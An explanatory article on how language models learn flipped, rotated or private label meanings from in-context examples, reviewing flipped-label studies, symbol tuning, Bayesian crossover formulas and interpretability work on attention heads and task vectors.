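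The model gives later examples more weight than earlier ones, so it starts to adjust straight away if a user changes her mind about her tags halfway through a conversation. This may be convenient, but it could also work against her. If she uses her private meaning at the start and then slips back into ordinary usage for a few messages, the slips will count for more than her earlier examples.

Kossen and colleagues also tried telling the model about the flip before showing it any examples. One prompt said that negative meant positive and positive meant negative, another told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and a third told it to flip the meaning of every answer. On film reviews, the prompts helped the 65-billion-weight Llama and the 40-billion-weight Falcon when there were few examples, and the prompts that described the flip helped most. This advantage then disappeared, sometimes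 after a dip in accuracy, and with many examples the models did no better than without a prompt and still did worse than with ordinary labels. The prompts had a surprisingly weak effect on the largest Llama 2 model.

These were base models or early instruction-tuned ones, so current assistants may not share their trouble with a plain statement. The researchers suspected that a more capable model could flip all its answers when told to, but they were less sure that telling it would also help it learn from flipped examples.

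### What further training changes

Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning new labels but worse at giving up old meanings. With arbitrary labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the matching PaLM model by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched a PaLM model almost eight times its size. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model followed the new meanings often enough to score below guessing on the original ones, even when every example was flipped. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning either teaches a model more about what labels mean or makes it rely more on what it already knows.

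Google tuned Flan-PaLM on some 1,800 tasks, many of them with instructions and natural labels. In such training, a model can often get the right answer from the instruction and the usual meanings of the labels, without learning anything from the examples. "Positive" always means positive, so the training never penalises the model for relying on that meaning.

Some kinds of instruction tuning may not have this effect. In the same experiments, flipped labels lowered accuracy especially clearly in the InstructGPT family, which OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions. If the paper is right that text-davinci-002 fell to 22.5%, the model that most strikingly overrode its prior beliefs was instruction-tuned. InstructGPT learned from requests that people wrote and from their judgements of the responses, which may fix the meanings of particular labels less firmly than Flan-PaLM's tasks do. The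 researchers did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to isolate the effect of tuning, because they could not tell whether the two had the same base model.

Krishna Kumar's experiment directly compares only one pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On four of the five two-class tasks, flipped examples lowered the base model's accuracy more than the tuned model's. The difference was largest for hate speech, where the base model scored 34.6% and the tuned model 53.7%. On the fifth task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, flipped examples lowered the tuned model's accuracy more. Instruction tuning thus seems to have made this model somewhat more likely to follow the labels' ordinary meanings, though flipped examples could still sway it.

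Training a model on arbitrary labels might teach it to rely on the examples in a prompt instead of the labels' usual meanings. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained it on 22 labelled text datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with numbers, strings of letters or unrelated words from a set of about 30,000. Each training prompt had between two and ten examples per class. The model could work out what a label such as "foo" meant only from the examples in that prompt, and the next prompt would use different labels.

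Symbol tuning helped most in the setting it was designed for, new tasks with arbitrary labels and no instructions. There, it raised the 62-billion-weight model's average accuracy from 50.5% to 60.3%. The untuned 540-billion-weight model, more than eight times as large, scored only 58.1%. But the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels fell by about 6 to 7 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to the new data and lost some of its prior knowledge.

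Symbol tuning made the models much better at following flipped labels, even though its training prompts contained no systematically flipped ones. Average accuracy, scored against the flipped labels, rose by 26.5 percentage points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the middle one and 34.0 for the largest. This mostly undid the damage from instruction tuning. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below random guessing because they kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. Afterwards, they averaged about the same as random guessing and scored clearly above it on only some of the datasets.

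These prompts had only four examples per class, compared with 16 in the earlier experiment, and the base PaLM models did no better on average than the symbol-tuned ones, so the small number of examples may explain some of the shortfall. When the researchers combined symbol tuning with ordinary instruction data, a small share of arbitrary labels was enough to improve performance with arbitrary labels in general, while performance with flipped labels kept improving as that share grew.

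Symbol tuning prepares a model for any user's labels, but a developer can also train a model for one particular convention. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts that contained examples of the task, then gave them examples again during testing. One test used a puzzle that lists steps and turns and asks whether someone who follows them ends up back at the start. In the flipped version, the right answer was "No" if the person returned to the start and "Yes" otherwise.

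Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion weights, did very poorly on the flipped puzzle when it had only examples in its prompt. Training on the task helped, and training with examples in the prompt helped most. A sentence explaining that all the answers were reversed improved the trained models further. The puzzle is harder than labelling a film review because the model has to solve it before reversing the answer, and a wrong answer may come from either step.

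With the same combination, a model learned some unfamiliar rules from far fewer examples. Agarwal and colleagues devised a task in which the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With examples alone, even 300 of them, Gemma 2 got less than 2% of the strings entirely right. After training with examples in the prompt, it needed only about 30 to get every string right. To use this approach, the shop owner would need someone to train a model on her tagged mail, which could be worth the trouble for a convention she uses every day.

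### Newer models and pictures that contradict expectations

The percentages from these flipped-label experiments are a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 would treat a user's flipped tags. The large models tested, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2, date from 2024 or earlier, and the 2025 models tested, such as Gemma 3, had at most 12 billion weights. Most of the experiments also recorded the model's immediate answer, so the model could not reason about the contradiction first, as many current assistants can.

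*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on models that take in pictures as well as text, including some models from 2026. Asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, such a model may answer "2" because it has learned that peacocks have two legs. The researchers used Google's Gemini to generate and edit realistic pictures of similar cases, including animals in the wrong colours and diamond-shaped stop signs. They compared these with ordinary pictures and gave the models up to 32 solved examples.

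If examples taught a model only the form of the answer, they should help about equally with altered and normal pictures. Instead, 16 examples raised the accuracy of the largest version of Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion weights, by 27.2 points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. For the version with 32 billion weights, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on the altered pictures and fell by 1.6 on the normal ones. Smaller versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures. Small models also gave much the same answers when the researchers shuffled the labels in the examples, which suggests that they had hardly used the labels.

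Other model families improved too. Across all the pictures, normal and altered, 16 examples raised the accuracy of two models released in 2026: Qwen3.5 (27 billion weights) from 44.1% to 74.5%, and Gemma 4 (31 billion) from 75.2% to 86.6%. The pattern resembles Wei and colleagues' finding with flipped labels, in that larger models more readily went against what they had learned.

This experiment only partly resembles learning a private convention, because its labels keep their usual meanings. "Three" still means three, and the picture shows that the answer is right. The examples only have to make the model's answer depend on the legs in the picture rather than on what it learned about birds in training. When the shop owner tags a pressing message "routine", nothing in the message supports that label, so the model can only infer it from her examples. Success with the odd peacocks is therefore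 encouraging for private conventions, but it is an easier test.

Wang and colleagues also found a limit unrelated to priors. Examples helped less when an altered animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. To find out why, the researchers asked the models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, with no animal to mislead them. Examples gave no consistent improvement, and for some numbers, such as 10 and 15, they made the answers worse. The models could not count that high reliably, and a few solved cases did not teach them to. A user whose labels depend on a distinction the model cannot make would have the same problem, even if her examples overrode the ordinary meaning of her words.

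## How the number of examples changes the answer

After eight film reviews with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about equally likely to use the labels' usual meanings or the user's. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed hundreds of examples to follow rotated labels as well as ordinary ones. The number of examples at which the two meanings become equally probable, called the crossover point, differs between models, tasks and users. Researchers have tried to predict it from how strongly a model is biased towards the usual meaning and how much each example reduces that bias.

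### Two explanations for the same tags

When the shop owner tags an urgent message "routine", either she is using the word in its usual sense and has made a mistake, or she has her own meaning for it. In the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues, a model infers which concept underlies its examples. Her case is a simple version with only two possible concepts, the word's usual meaning and her own.

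Suppose that before the model sees any tags, the odds that a user has a private meaning for "routine" are 1 to 999, and that people follow their own convention nine times in ten. An urgent message tagged "routine" is then nine times as likely if the user has a private meaning as if she doesn't, so by Bayes' rule each such message multiplies the odds by nine. The odds rise to 9 to 999 after one message, 81 to 999 after two and 729 to 999 after three, which is a probability of 42%. A fourth message raises the probability to 87%.

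Each message carried the same evidence, although the probability hardly moved at first. The pattern is easier to see in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log odds are 0 when the probability is 50%, 2 when it is 88% and 4 when it is 98%, and they are negative below 50%. Multiplying the odds by nine adds 2.2 to the log odds, so in this example they climb in equal steps from −6.9 to −4.7, −2.5, −0.3 and 1.9. A function called the sigmoid turns them back into a probability:

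probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log odds)).

Its graph is S-shaped, with a steep middle and flat ends. Steady evidence can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour.

Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model rules out the wrong concepts as it sees more examples. Their proof assumes that the model learned the right concept in training, and that each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by a list of unrelated examples, which looks unlike ordinary text. A model's training data probably included the idea of reversed labels, but the model may have no existing concept for a rule that the shop owner made up.

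### A formula with diminishing returns

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the two-concept account into a formula that they could fit to real models. They count the labels that contradict each concept. If all *N* examples follow the user's meaning, all *N* contradict the usual one, so the evidence for the user's meaning grows in proportion to *N*.

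They then reduce this evidence by a factor of *N*^(−α), because earlier studies had found that a model's predictions improve quickly over the first examples in a prompt and ever more slowly after that. The derivation follows Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, who used a similar discount for the evidence that small networks gather during training. The result is

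log odds of the user's meaning = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

Here *b* is the prior, expressed as log odds, and is negative when the model favours the usual meaning. The number γ sets how much the examples count, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly their value diminishes. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount, as it would for a strict Bayesian learner choosing between these two concepts. At the crossover point *N*\* the log odds are zero, which gives

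*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

An earlier equation in the paper has the signs inside the sigmoid reversed, which would make the probability fall as examples accumulate. The researchers fitted the version above.

The following figures are only an illustration, with *b* = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the user's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 1 | −3.2 | 4% |
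| 9 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 98% |

The first example adds 0.8 to the log odds, and the 25th adds about 0.08. If every example had added as much as the first, five would have been enough to reach 50%.

Diminishing returns also make the crossover point very sensitive to the other numbers. If the prior strengthens from −4 to −6, the crossover point moves from 25 examples to about 56. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 has almost the same effect, and lowering it to 0.4 reduces the crossover point to about 15. Forecasting when a model will adopt a new user's tags therefore requires good estimates of all three numbers.

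### Users who slip

Real users are less consistent than experimenters. If a quarter of the shop owner's tags are slips back into ordinary usage, only half the evidence remains, because in the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues each slip cancels one tag that follows her convention. This moves the crossover point in the illustration from 25 examples to 100. The crossover would be at about 39 examples if 10% of her tags were slips, and at 625 if 40% were. At 50%, the tags would cancel out and no number of examples would be enough.

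The same reasoning applies to a shifted boundary, such as "urgent" used only for pressing messages about money, where most examples fit both meanings. Examples that fit both meanings add no evidence, but they still increase *N* and so deepen the discount. If only a quarter of her examples distinguished the two meanings, the illustrative crossover point would be 400 examples, 100 of them informative. She would need only 25 if she chose only informative messages. Uninformative examples probably do less harm than this, but it is still sensible to choose messages on which her rule differs from everyone else's.

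These are extrapolations, because every label in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues followed the target concept. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* provides the closest evidence on mixed labels, reporting that flipped labels disturb larger models more. Larger models may therefore learn a private convention sooner but be more easily misled by a user's labelling mistakes.

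With enough examples, a model choosing between only two meanings should become almost certain of the shop owner's private one, even if a quarter of her tags are slips. A learner with more options might instead conclude that she tags pressing messages "routine" three times in four, and give that tag a probability of 75%. Language models can do something similar. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) found that models given examples of several tasks at once divide their probability among the tasks, and that larger models reproduce the proportions more accurately. Reproducing the shop owner's slips would be a mistake in a tagging tool, because she wants the tag she meant.

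### Tests with personas and flipped labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on personas. One persona was psychopathic, one was Machiavellian and one was narcissistic. Another believed that nothing is right or wrong, and another that life has no meaning. Each persona had a set of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, and the in-character answer was "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 earlier exchanges answered in character and then answered a new question. The probability that it answered in character started low and rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of exchanges increased.

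The researchers also shifted the prior directly with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity. In the formula, steering raises or lowers *b* without changing the evidence from the examples. They fitted the formula to results from most steering strengths and used it to predict the results for the others. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. For the crossover points it was 0.97, and for two other models of similar size it was 0.91 and 0.97.

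These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers held out conditions with different steering strengths, but the fit used every number of examples from 0 to 128, so the test doesn't show that someone could forecast a model's behaviour after a hundred examples from its first ten answers. They also picked personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, and many S-shaped curves would correlate closely with probabilities that rise from near 0 to near 1.

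The persona experiments also differ from private labelling conventions, because "Yes" and "No" keep their usual meanings and only the character giving the answers changes. In a further experiment that came closer, the researchers asked the model to judge the sentiment of financial news with the three labels rotated, as in the earlier test of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation was 0.96, and this model needed many more examples to learn new meanings for familiar words than it had needed to play an unfamiliar character.

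A Llama model with 70 billion weights began to match the personas after only a few examples, and the formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. This agrees with the finding that larger models override their priors more easily. In the formula, either a weaker prior or more evidence per example produces a faster switch, so the speed alone does not show why the larger model changed sooner. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

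### Other curves fit too

If a Bayesian curve closely fits how a model improves with more examples, that does not prove the model is doing Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial data and measured how prediction improved with more examples. They then fitted a Bayesian curve and three non-Bayesian curves to all the data. The typical error was between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average value for all four, and the Bayesian curve fitted marginally worse than the others.

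The curves differed more when the researchers fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve's error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the best of the others and 11.4% for the worst. This is better evidence for the Bayesian account, though it comes from very small networks. In this Bayesian formula, evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of examples, whereas in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues each new example adds less than the last. Both formulas still fit their own data well.

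Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages, taking the model's mean probability over 100 random sequences for each number of examples. Such an average can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly in each conversation, say after 10 examples in some and after 40 in others. The crossover point therefore describes a typical conversation, and the crossover in the shop owner's conversation could be far from it. The researchers acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data, and compare this to findings that people's judgements can be poor individually but close to optimal in aggregate.

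### Inconsistent predictions

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) challenged the Bayesian account more directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian learner's must be when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Suppose a model has read 50 of the shop owner's tags and predicts the next one. It could instead invent 20 more tags, read them as if they were real, and then predict. The invented tags contain no new information about the shop owner, so if the model repeats this many times from the same 50 tags, the average of its later predictions should equal its original one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Without it, a model's predictions can shift on average just because it read tags it invented.

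Falck and colleagues ran this test on simulated coin flips, random numbers and short records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more common when they generated 100. On the random numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with new data than a Bayesian learner's would.

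They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The tasks were small and artificial, and the models are now old, but these limitations only slightly weaken the conclusion, because an exact Bayesian learner should have had no trouble with a coin-flip task.

### When later examples count for more

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues uses only the number of examples, not their order, whereas Kossen and colleagues found that models favour the most recent labels. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) fitted the predictions of six small models with a Bayesian learner that gradually discounts old evidence. The best fit always included some discounting, and more for the instruction-tuned versions. However, the researchers had changed the odds halfway through each sequence, so a learner that never discounted old evidence would have done badly.

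In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models one letter per turn, typically 40 in all, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Every letter should count equally, so forgetting is always a mistake in this task. When seven models answered directly, the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest, and the answers were often no better than guessing.

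Forgetting could delay the crossover point or prevent it. Suppose each new example adds 0.8 to the log odds, but the evidence from earlier examples shrinks by a fifth each time. The total evidence then approaches 4 but never exceeds it. If the prior is −4 and does not fade, the user's meaning would never become more probable than the usual one, however many examples she gave. If the earlier evidence shrank by only a tenth each time, the total would approach 8, and the probability of her meaning would level off at 98%.

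A limit of this kind could explain why predictions on flipped labels levelled off in the experiments by Kossen and colleagues. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence grows slowly but without limit, so any plateau should end if the user supplies enough examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success with hundreds of rotated labels favours unlimited growth for that model. The two kinds of curve look similar over a few dozen examples, so telling them apart would require much longer prompts.

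### The same probability with different amounts of evidence

Two models can give the shop owner's meaning the same probability and still change that probability by different amounts after her next few tags. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how easily new evidence changes a model's estimate. They gave a model the results of 64 coin tosses, then 16 more, and recorded how far its estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses carried the same weight as the original 64, which would be 64 for an ideal learner.

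Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them individually, and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that models estimate the strength of their evidence again each time from the text they are given, rather than keeping a running count.

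The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the form of the examples as well as their number. A tool might save space by replacing the shop owner's 64 tagged messages with a summary of how often she used each tag for each kind of message. The model might give the same answers at first, but then stop using her convention too easily or keep using it after she had changed it. The way examples are delivered can also matter. In *BayesBench*, small models gave visibly different predictions depending on whether coin flips arrived one per turn or all in a single prompt, though the difference shrank in larger models.

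### What remains of the Bayesian account

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the rules of exact Bayesian inference and measure how much worse this makes their predictions. They give the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. After 256 observations of a two-valued sequence, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights lost only 0.020 bits per prediction compared with a Bayesian learner, and one with 14 billion lost 0.011. With four possible values, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022. The researchers mixed in 1% random guessing to avoid extreme probabilities, but this hardly affects the result.

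Their answer to Falck and colleagues, that a model can be inconsistent and still predict nearly as well as a consistent learner, is convincing but limited. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples cannot increase its expected loss against the Bayesian answer. A tagging tool could therefore shuffle the shop owner's messages, query the model several times and average its predictions, as long as she hadn't changed her convention partway through. But the small losses were measured on sequences of symbols, which have no usual meaning to overcome, so they do not show that models come equally close to the Bayesian answer when labels are flipped.

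The account's general pattern is more reliable than its exact numbers. A stronger prior takes more examples to overcome, and consistent examples help more than mixed ones. The model's behaviour can change quickly near the crossover point after barely changing before it, so a user who gives up after ten examples may have stopped just before the model would have started to follow her labelling convention. Finding that point requires testing the particular model and task.

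Models that reason in writing before they answer may come closer to the Bayesian ideal. In the letter-counting task, Xue and colleagues found that thinking made every letter count almost equally, because the models reread the letters and wrote down running totals. Li and colleagues found much the same with coin tosses. When three of their models wrote out the counts first, 64 tosses in the prompt carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether the prompt listed or summarised them. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons before it answers, and Gemini 4 Argon also came close to 64 with both the list and the summary, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight of the full list.

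Learning a private convention is harder than counting letters or coins, because the model must also work out what each example is evidence for. Still, a model that writes "she has tagged nine pressing messages, eight of them as 'routine'" has gathered the relevant evidence in one place, so it no longer depends on how much the earliest messages still influence its answer.

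## What happens inside the model

A model that answers immediately, without writing out a tally first, has to combine all the shop owner's examples while computing a single word. Researchers can follow that computation in open models, whose weights anyone can download. They record the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, then change some of them and check how the answer changes.

### From the prompt to a tag

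Suppose each line of the owner's prompt has a message, an arrow and a tag, except the last, which is "You charged my card twice →". The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers (36 in the small model Qwen3-4B), and each layer adds something to every hidden state.

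Much of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the token's hidden state. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so any information about the owner's tags in the final arrow's hidden state came through attention heads.

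After the last layer, the model picks the next word using only the hidden state of the final arrow. This step, called the unembedding, uses a vector for every word in the model's vocabulary. The more closely a word's vector lines up with the hidden state, the higher the word scores, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. For the model to tag the message correctly, "plum" has to outscore "slate" and every other word.

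Because the hidden state is a running sum, researchers can calculate how much one head added to the score of "plum". They can also remove a head's contribution (ablation) or copy numbers from one run into another, as Liu did to locate the fixation on "cat".

### Induction heads and task vectors

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains A then B, and later A again, the head makes B more likely. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) attributes this to two attention heads working together. It credits the discovery to Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that induction heads appear at the point in training when in-context learning sharply improves.

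The owner's prompt ends with an arrow, and a tag follows each earlier arrow. An induction head that only matches arrows will therefore copy "plum" and "slate" alike. This narrows the prediction to the tags in use but doesn't determine which one is correct.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether models compress a set of examples into a single hidden state. They gave models examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a dummy word and an arrow. They then took the arrow's hidden state from a middle layer and inserted it into a second run that contained only a new country and an arrow. The models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor the inserted state, they reached only 10 to 20%.

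Hendel and colleagues call the inserted state a task vector, and a model can follow it over the examples in a prompt. In one test, the examples changed verbs to the past tense, but the vector came from a task that changed them to "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar tests, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

However, most of the 18 tasks were familiar, such as translation and antonyms, so a task vector might only need to identify something the model learned in training. A vector for the owner's convention would also have to contain the link between "plum" and pressing messages, which the model never saw in training. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but states that how such vectors form and work is poorly understood.

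### Finding the label set and choosing within it

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by altering the prompt. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) searched for the attention heads responsible for each ability. They tested six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion weights on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt.

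Their method uses the unembedding's word vectors. The vectors for "plum" and "slate" define a plane within the much larger space of possible hidden states. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this plane:

recognition score = ‖*P a*‖.

Here *a* is the head's output at the final token, and *P* projects it onto the space spanned by the label words. The learning score measures how strongly that part favours the right label over the wrong ones:

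learning score = average of *a* · (*u*(right) − *u*(wrong)) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖*P a*‖,

where *u* is a label's vector. The table gives the scores of three imaginary heads when the right tag is "plum", assuming that the two label vectors have length 1 and are at right angles.

| What the head does | Push towards "plum" | Push towards "slate" | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
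| Raises both tags equally | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Raises "plum" and lowers "slate" | 1 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Raises only "plum" | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the real models, attention heads with high recognition scores moved the hidden state towards the space of label words, and those with high learning scores rotated it within that space towards the right label.

Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the share of answers in the label set by only about 10%. In the owner's case, a model without its recognition heads would often answer with something other than her tags, while one without its learning heads would mostly use her tags but often pick the wrong one.

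Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts that had no examples. The recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. The learning heads' outputs helped more when the task was to write a short film review with a requested sentiment, positive or negative. A review can use any words, so there is no small set of labels to recognise.

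Induction heads were mainly recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for recognition, but only at about the top 50% for learning, roughly the same as randomly chosen heads. Removing them had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. One would expect this of heads that copy every tag after an arrow. But the scoring may exaggerate the pattern, because even a head that copies only the right tag, like the last one in the table, gets a high recognition score and less than the maximum learning score.

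Yang and colleagues also tested arbitrary labels, replacing labels such as "negative" and "positive" with "0" and "1". Removing the recognition heads then had little effect, but removing the learning heads did as much damage as before. The learning heads, which choose between classes, therefore seem to keep working under new names, while other heads supply the names. This is harder to reconcile with their finding that recognition heads are more alike across datasets than learning heads are. Several of the datasets are versions of the same task, which may explain some of that similarity.

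### Working out the answer before choosing the word

A user who tags urgent messages "plum" is still asking the model to identify urgent messages, but with a different label. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that models handle such labels in two steps. In the first, inference, the model produces an answer in a form that does not depend on the label words. In the second, verbalisation, it converts that answer into the label used in the examples.

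The researchers tested this with two runs of a model. In the first, the examples used "true" and "false" to mark whether one sentence follows from another, and the model was going to answer "true". In the second, "cat" stood for true and "dog" for false, and the model was going to answer "dog" for a different pair of sentences. They copied the final token's hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second. If that state contained the answer but not yet the word for it, the second run should output "cat", which neither run would have produced on its own.

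In Gemma-7B, copying the state at layer 17 or earlier usually left the answer as "dog". Copying it at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label sets, including "foo" and "bar". From layer 21 onwards, the answer was increasingly "true", presumably because the model had already selected a word by that point in the first run. The pattern was similar in three other models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and when the task was to judge film reviews or sort news by topic. In the news task, some copied states produced "politics" for the category "world", although "politics" was in neither label set. Those states apparently carried a meaning that the later layers could not reliably convert into the required word.

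Tao and colleagues also tested whether the copied state contained the answer or only described the test sentences, leaving the later layers to solve the task. They kept the labels "true" and "false" in both runs but gave the first run a different task, such as detecting a negation. The second run often produced the answer to the first run's task, so the earlier layers must have computed that answer. The success rates varied more than in the main experiment, and the researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence.

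On this account, a pure renaming requires only verbalisation to change. The model can determine whether a message needs an answer today as it would for anyone else, then write "plum", or "routine" if the owner has swapped her tags. A shifted boundary requires inference to change. If "urgent" covers only pressing messages where money is at risk, the model still uses the usual words but must also determine whether each pressing message puts money at risk. A model could therefore follow renamed tags well and shifted ones badly.

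Tao and colleagues did not test shifted boundaries, so this is a prediction from their account. Their method does suggest that changing the first step is harder. With new label words, examples alone were enough for most models and tasks. When they changed the task itself, they had to add written instructions, because no format they tried without instructions was accurate enough.

Gao and Gao give a possible reason. Their models never learned to label words by their third letter, or by whether some count was odd or even, however many examples they saw. The hidden states contained no simple signal for these properties. When the researchers inserted a signal for the class by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later steps could use the class once it was there. The owner's rule about money may be easier to learn, since a language model probably already distinguishes complaints about money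 from other complaints. Her examples would then only have to link the label "urgent" to that distinction.

### Where the model keeps the mapping

In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the link between inputs and labels in Mistral-7B, using film reviews with arbitrary labels. They found the main directions in which the hidden states varied at each layer, then used the unembedding to see which words those directions matched. The match with words such as "happy" and "sad" peaked at layer 15, although the examples did not use such words as labels. Adding more of the negative direction to the hidden state steadily raised the score of the label that stood for negative reviews.

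Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores the mapping in layer 15. But "happy" and "sad" describe the classes and don't show which label goes with which class, so this layer may hold something closer to the answer that Tao and colleagues attribute to inference.

The evidence for how the model applies the mapping is stronger. About 5% of the attention heads noticeably affected the answer, most of them in layers 18 and 19. These heads attended most to the labels of examples in the same class as the new review. When the researchers swapped the attention paid to the two classes' labels in 20 of these heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 11%, far below chance, because the model now gave the opposite label nearly every time.

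Sun and colleagues trained just 32 of these heads, out of the model's 1,024, on tasks with arbitrary labels, much as symbol tuning trains a whole model. Average accuracy on four classification tasks rose from 68.7% to 83.7%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 52%. Training all the weights raised average accuracy only to 73.3% and cut the MMLU score to 31%.

Gao and Gao locate the mapping more precisely. In their three small models, each label token's hidden state contains both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class there. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. The upper-layer heads work like induction heads, except that they match meaning instead of identical tokens. The owner's convention would thus be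 spread over her prompt, with one entry at each tag.

To separate the effects of the labels and the sentences, the researchers swapped the labels in one set of prompts and replaced a sentence with one from the other class in another set. An attention head uses one set of numbers to weight each token and another to determine what it copies from that token. The label swap acted mainly through what the heads copied, and the sentence change mainly through the weights.

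Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao traced part of this improvement to a signal inside the model that some label has appeared more than once. Without that signal, the copying heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no label. When the researchers trained tiny models from scratch, such a signal developed only if copying an unrepeated label did not help in training. Using each tag at least twice should therefore help, although Llama-3.2-3B depended on repetition much less.

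About two dozen other heads in Qwen3-4B counteract a preference for the most recent label. Without them, the model favoured whichever label came last. The preference for recent labels that Kossen and colleagues observed may therefore be what remains of a larger preference after a model has partly corrected for it.

### Whether the usual answer survives

In an early study, *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave 11 models, including GPT-J, up to 40 examples with either correct or systematically swapped labels. They then obtained predictions from intermediate layers by applying the unembedding to the hidden states, as if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with both kinds of examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged at around layer 14 on nearly every dataset, rising with correct labels and falling with swapped ones.

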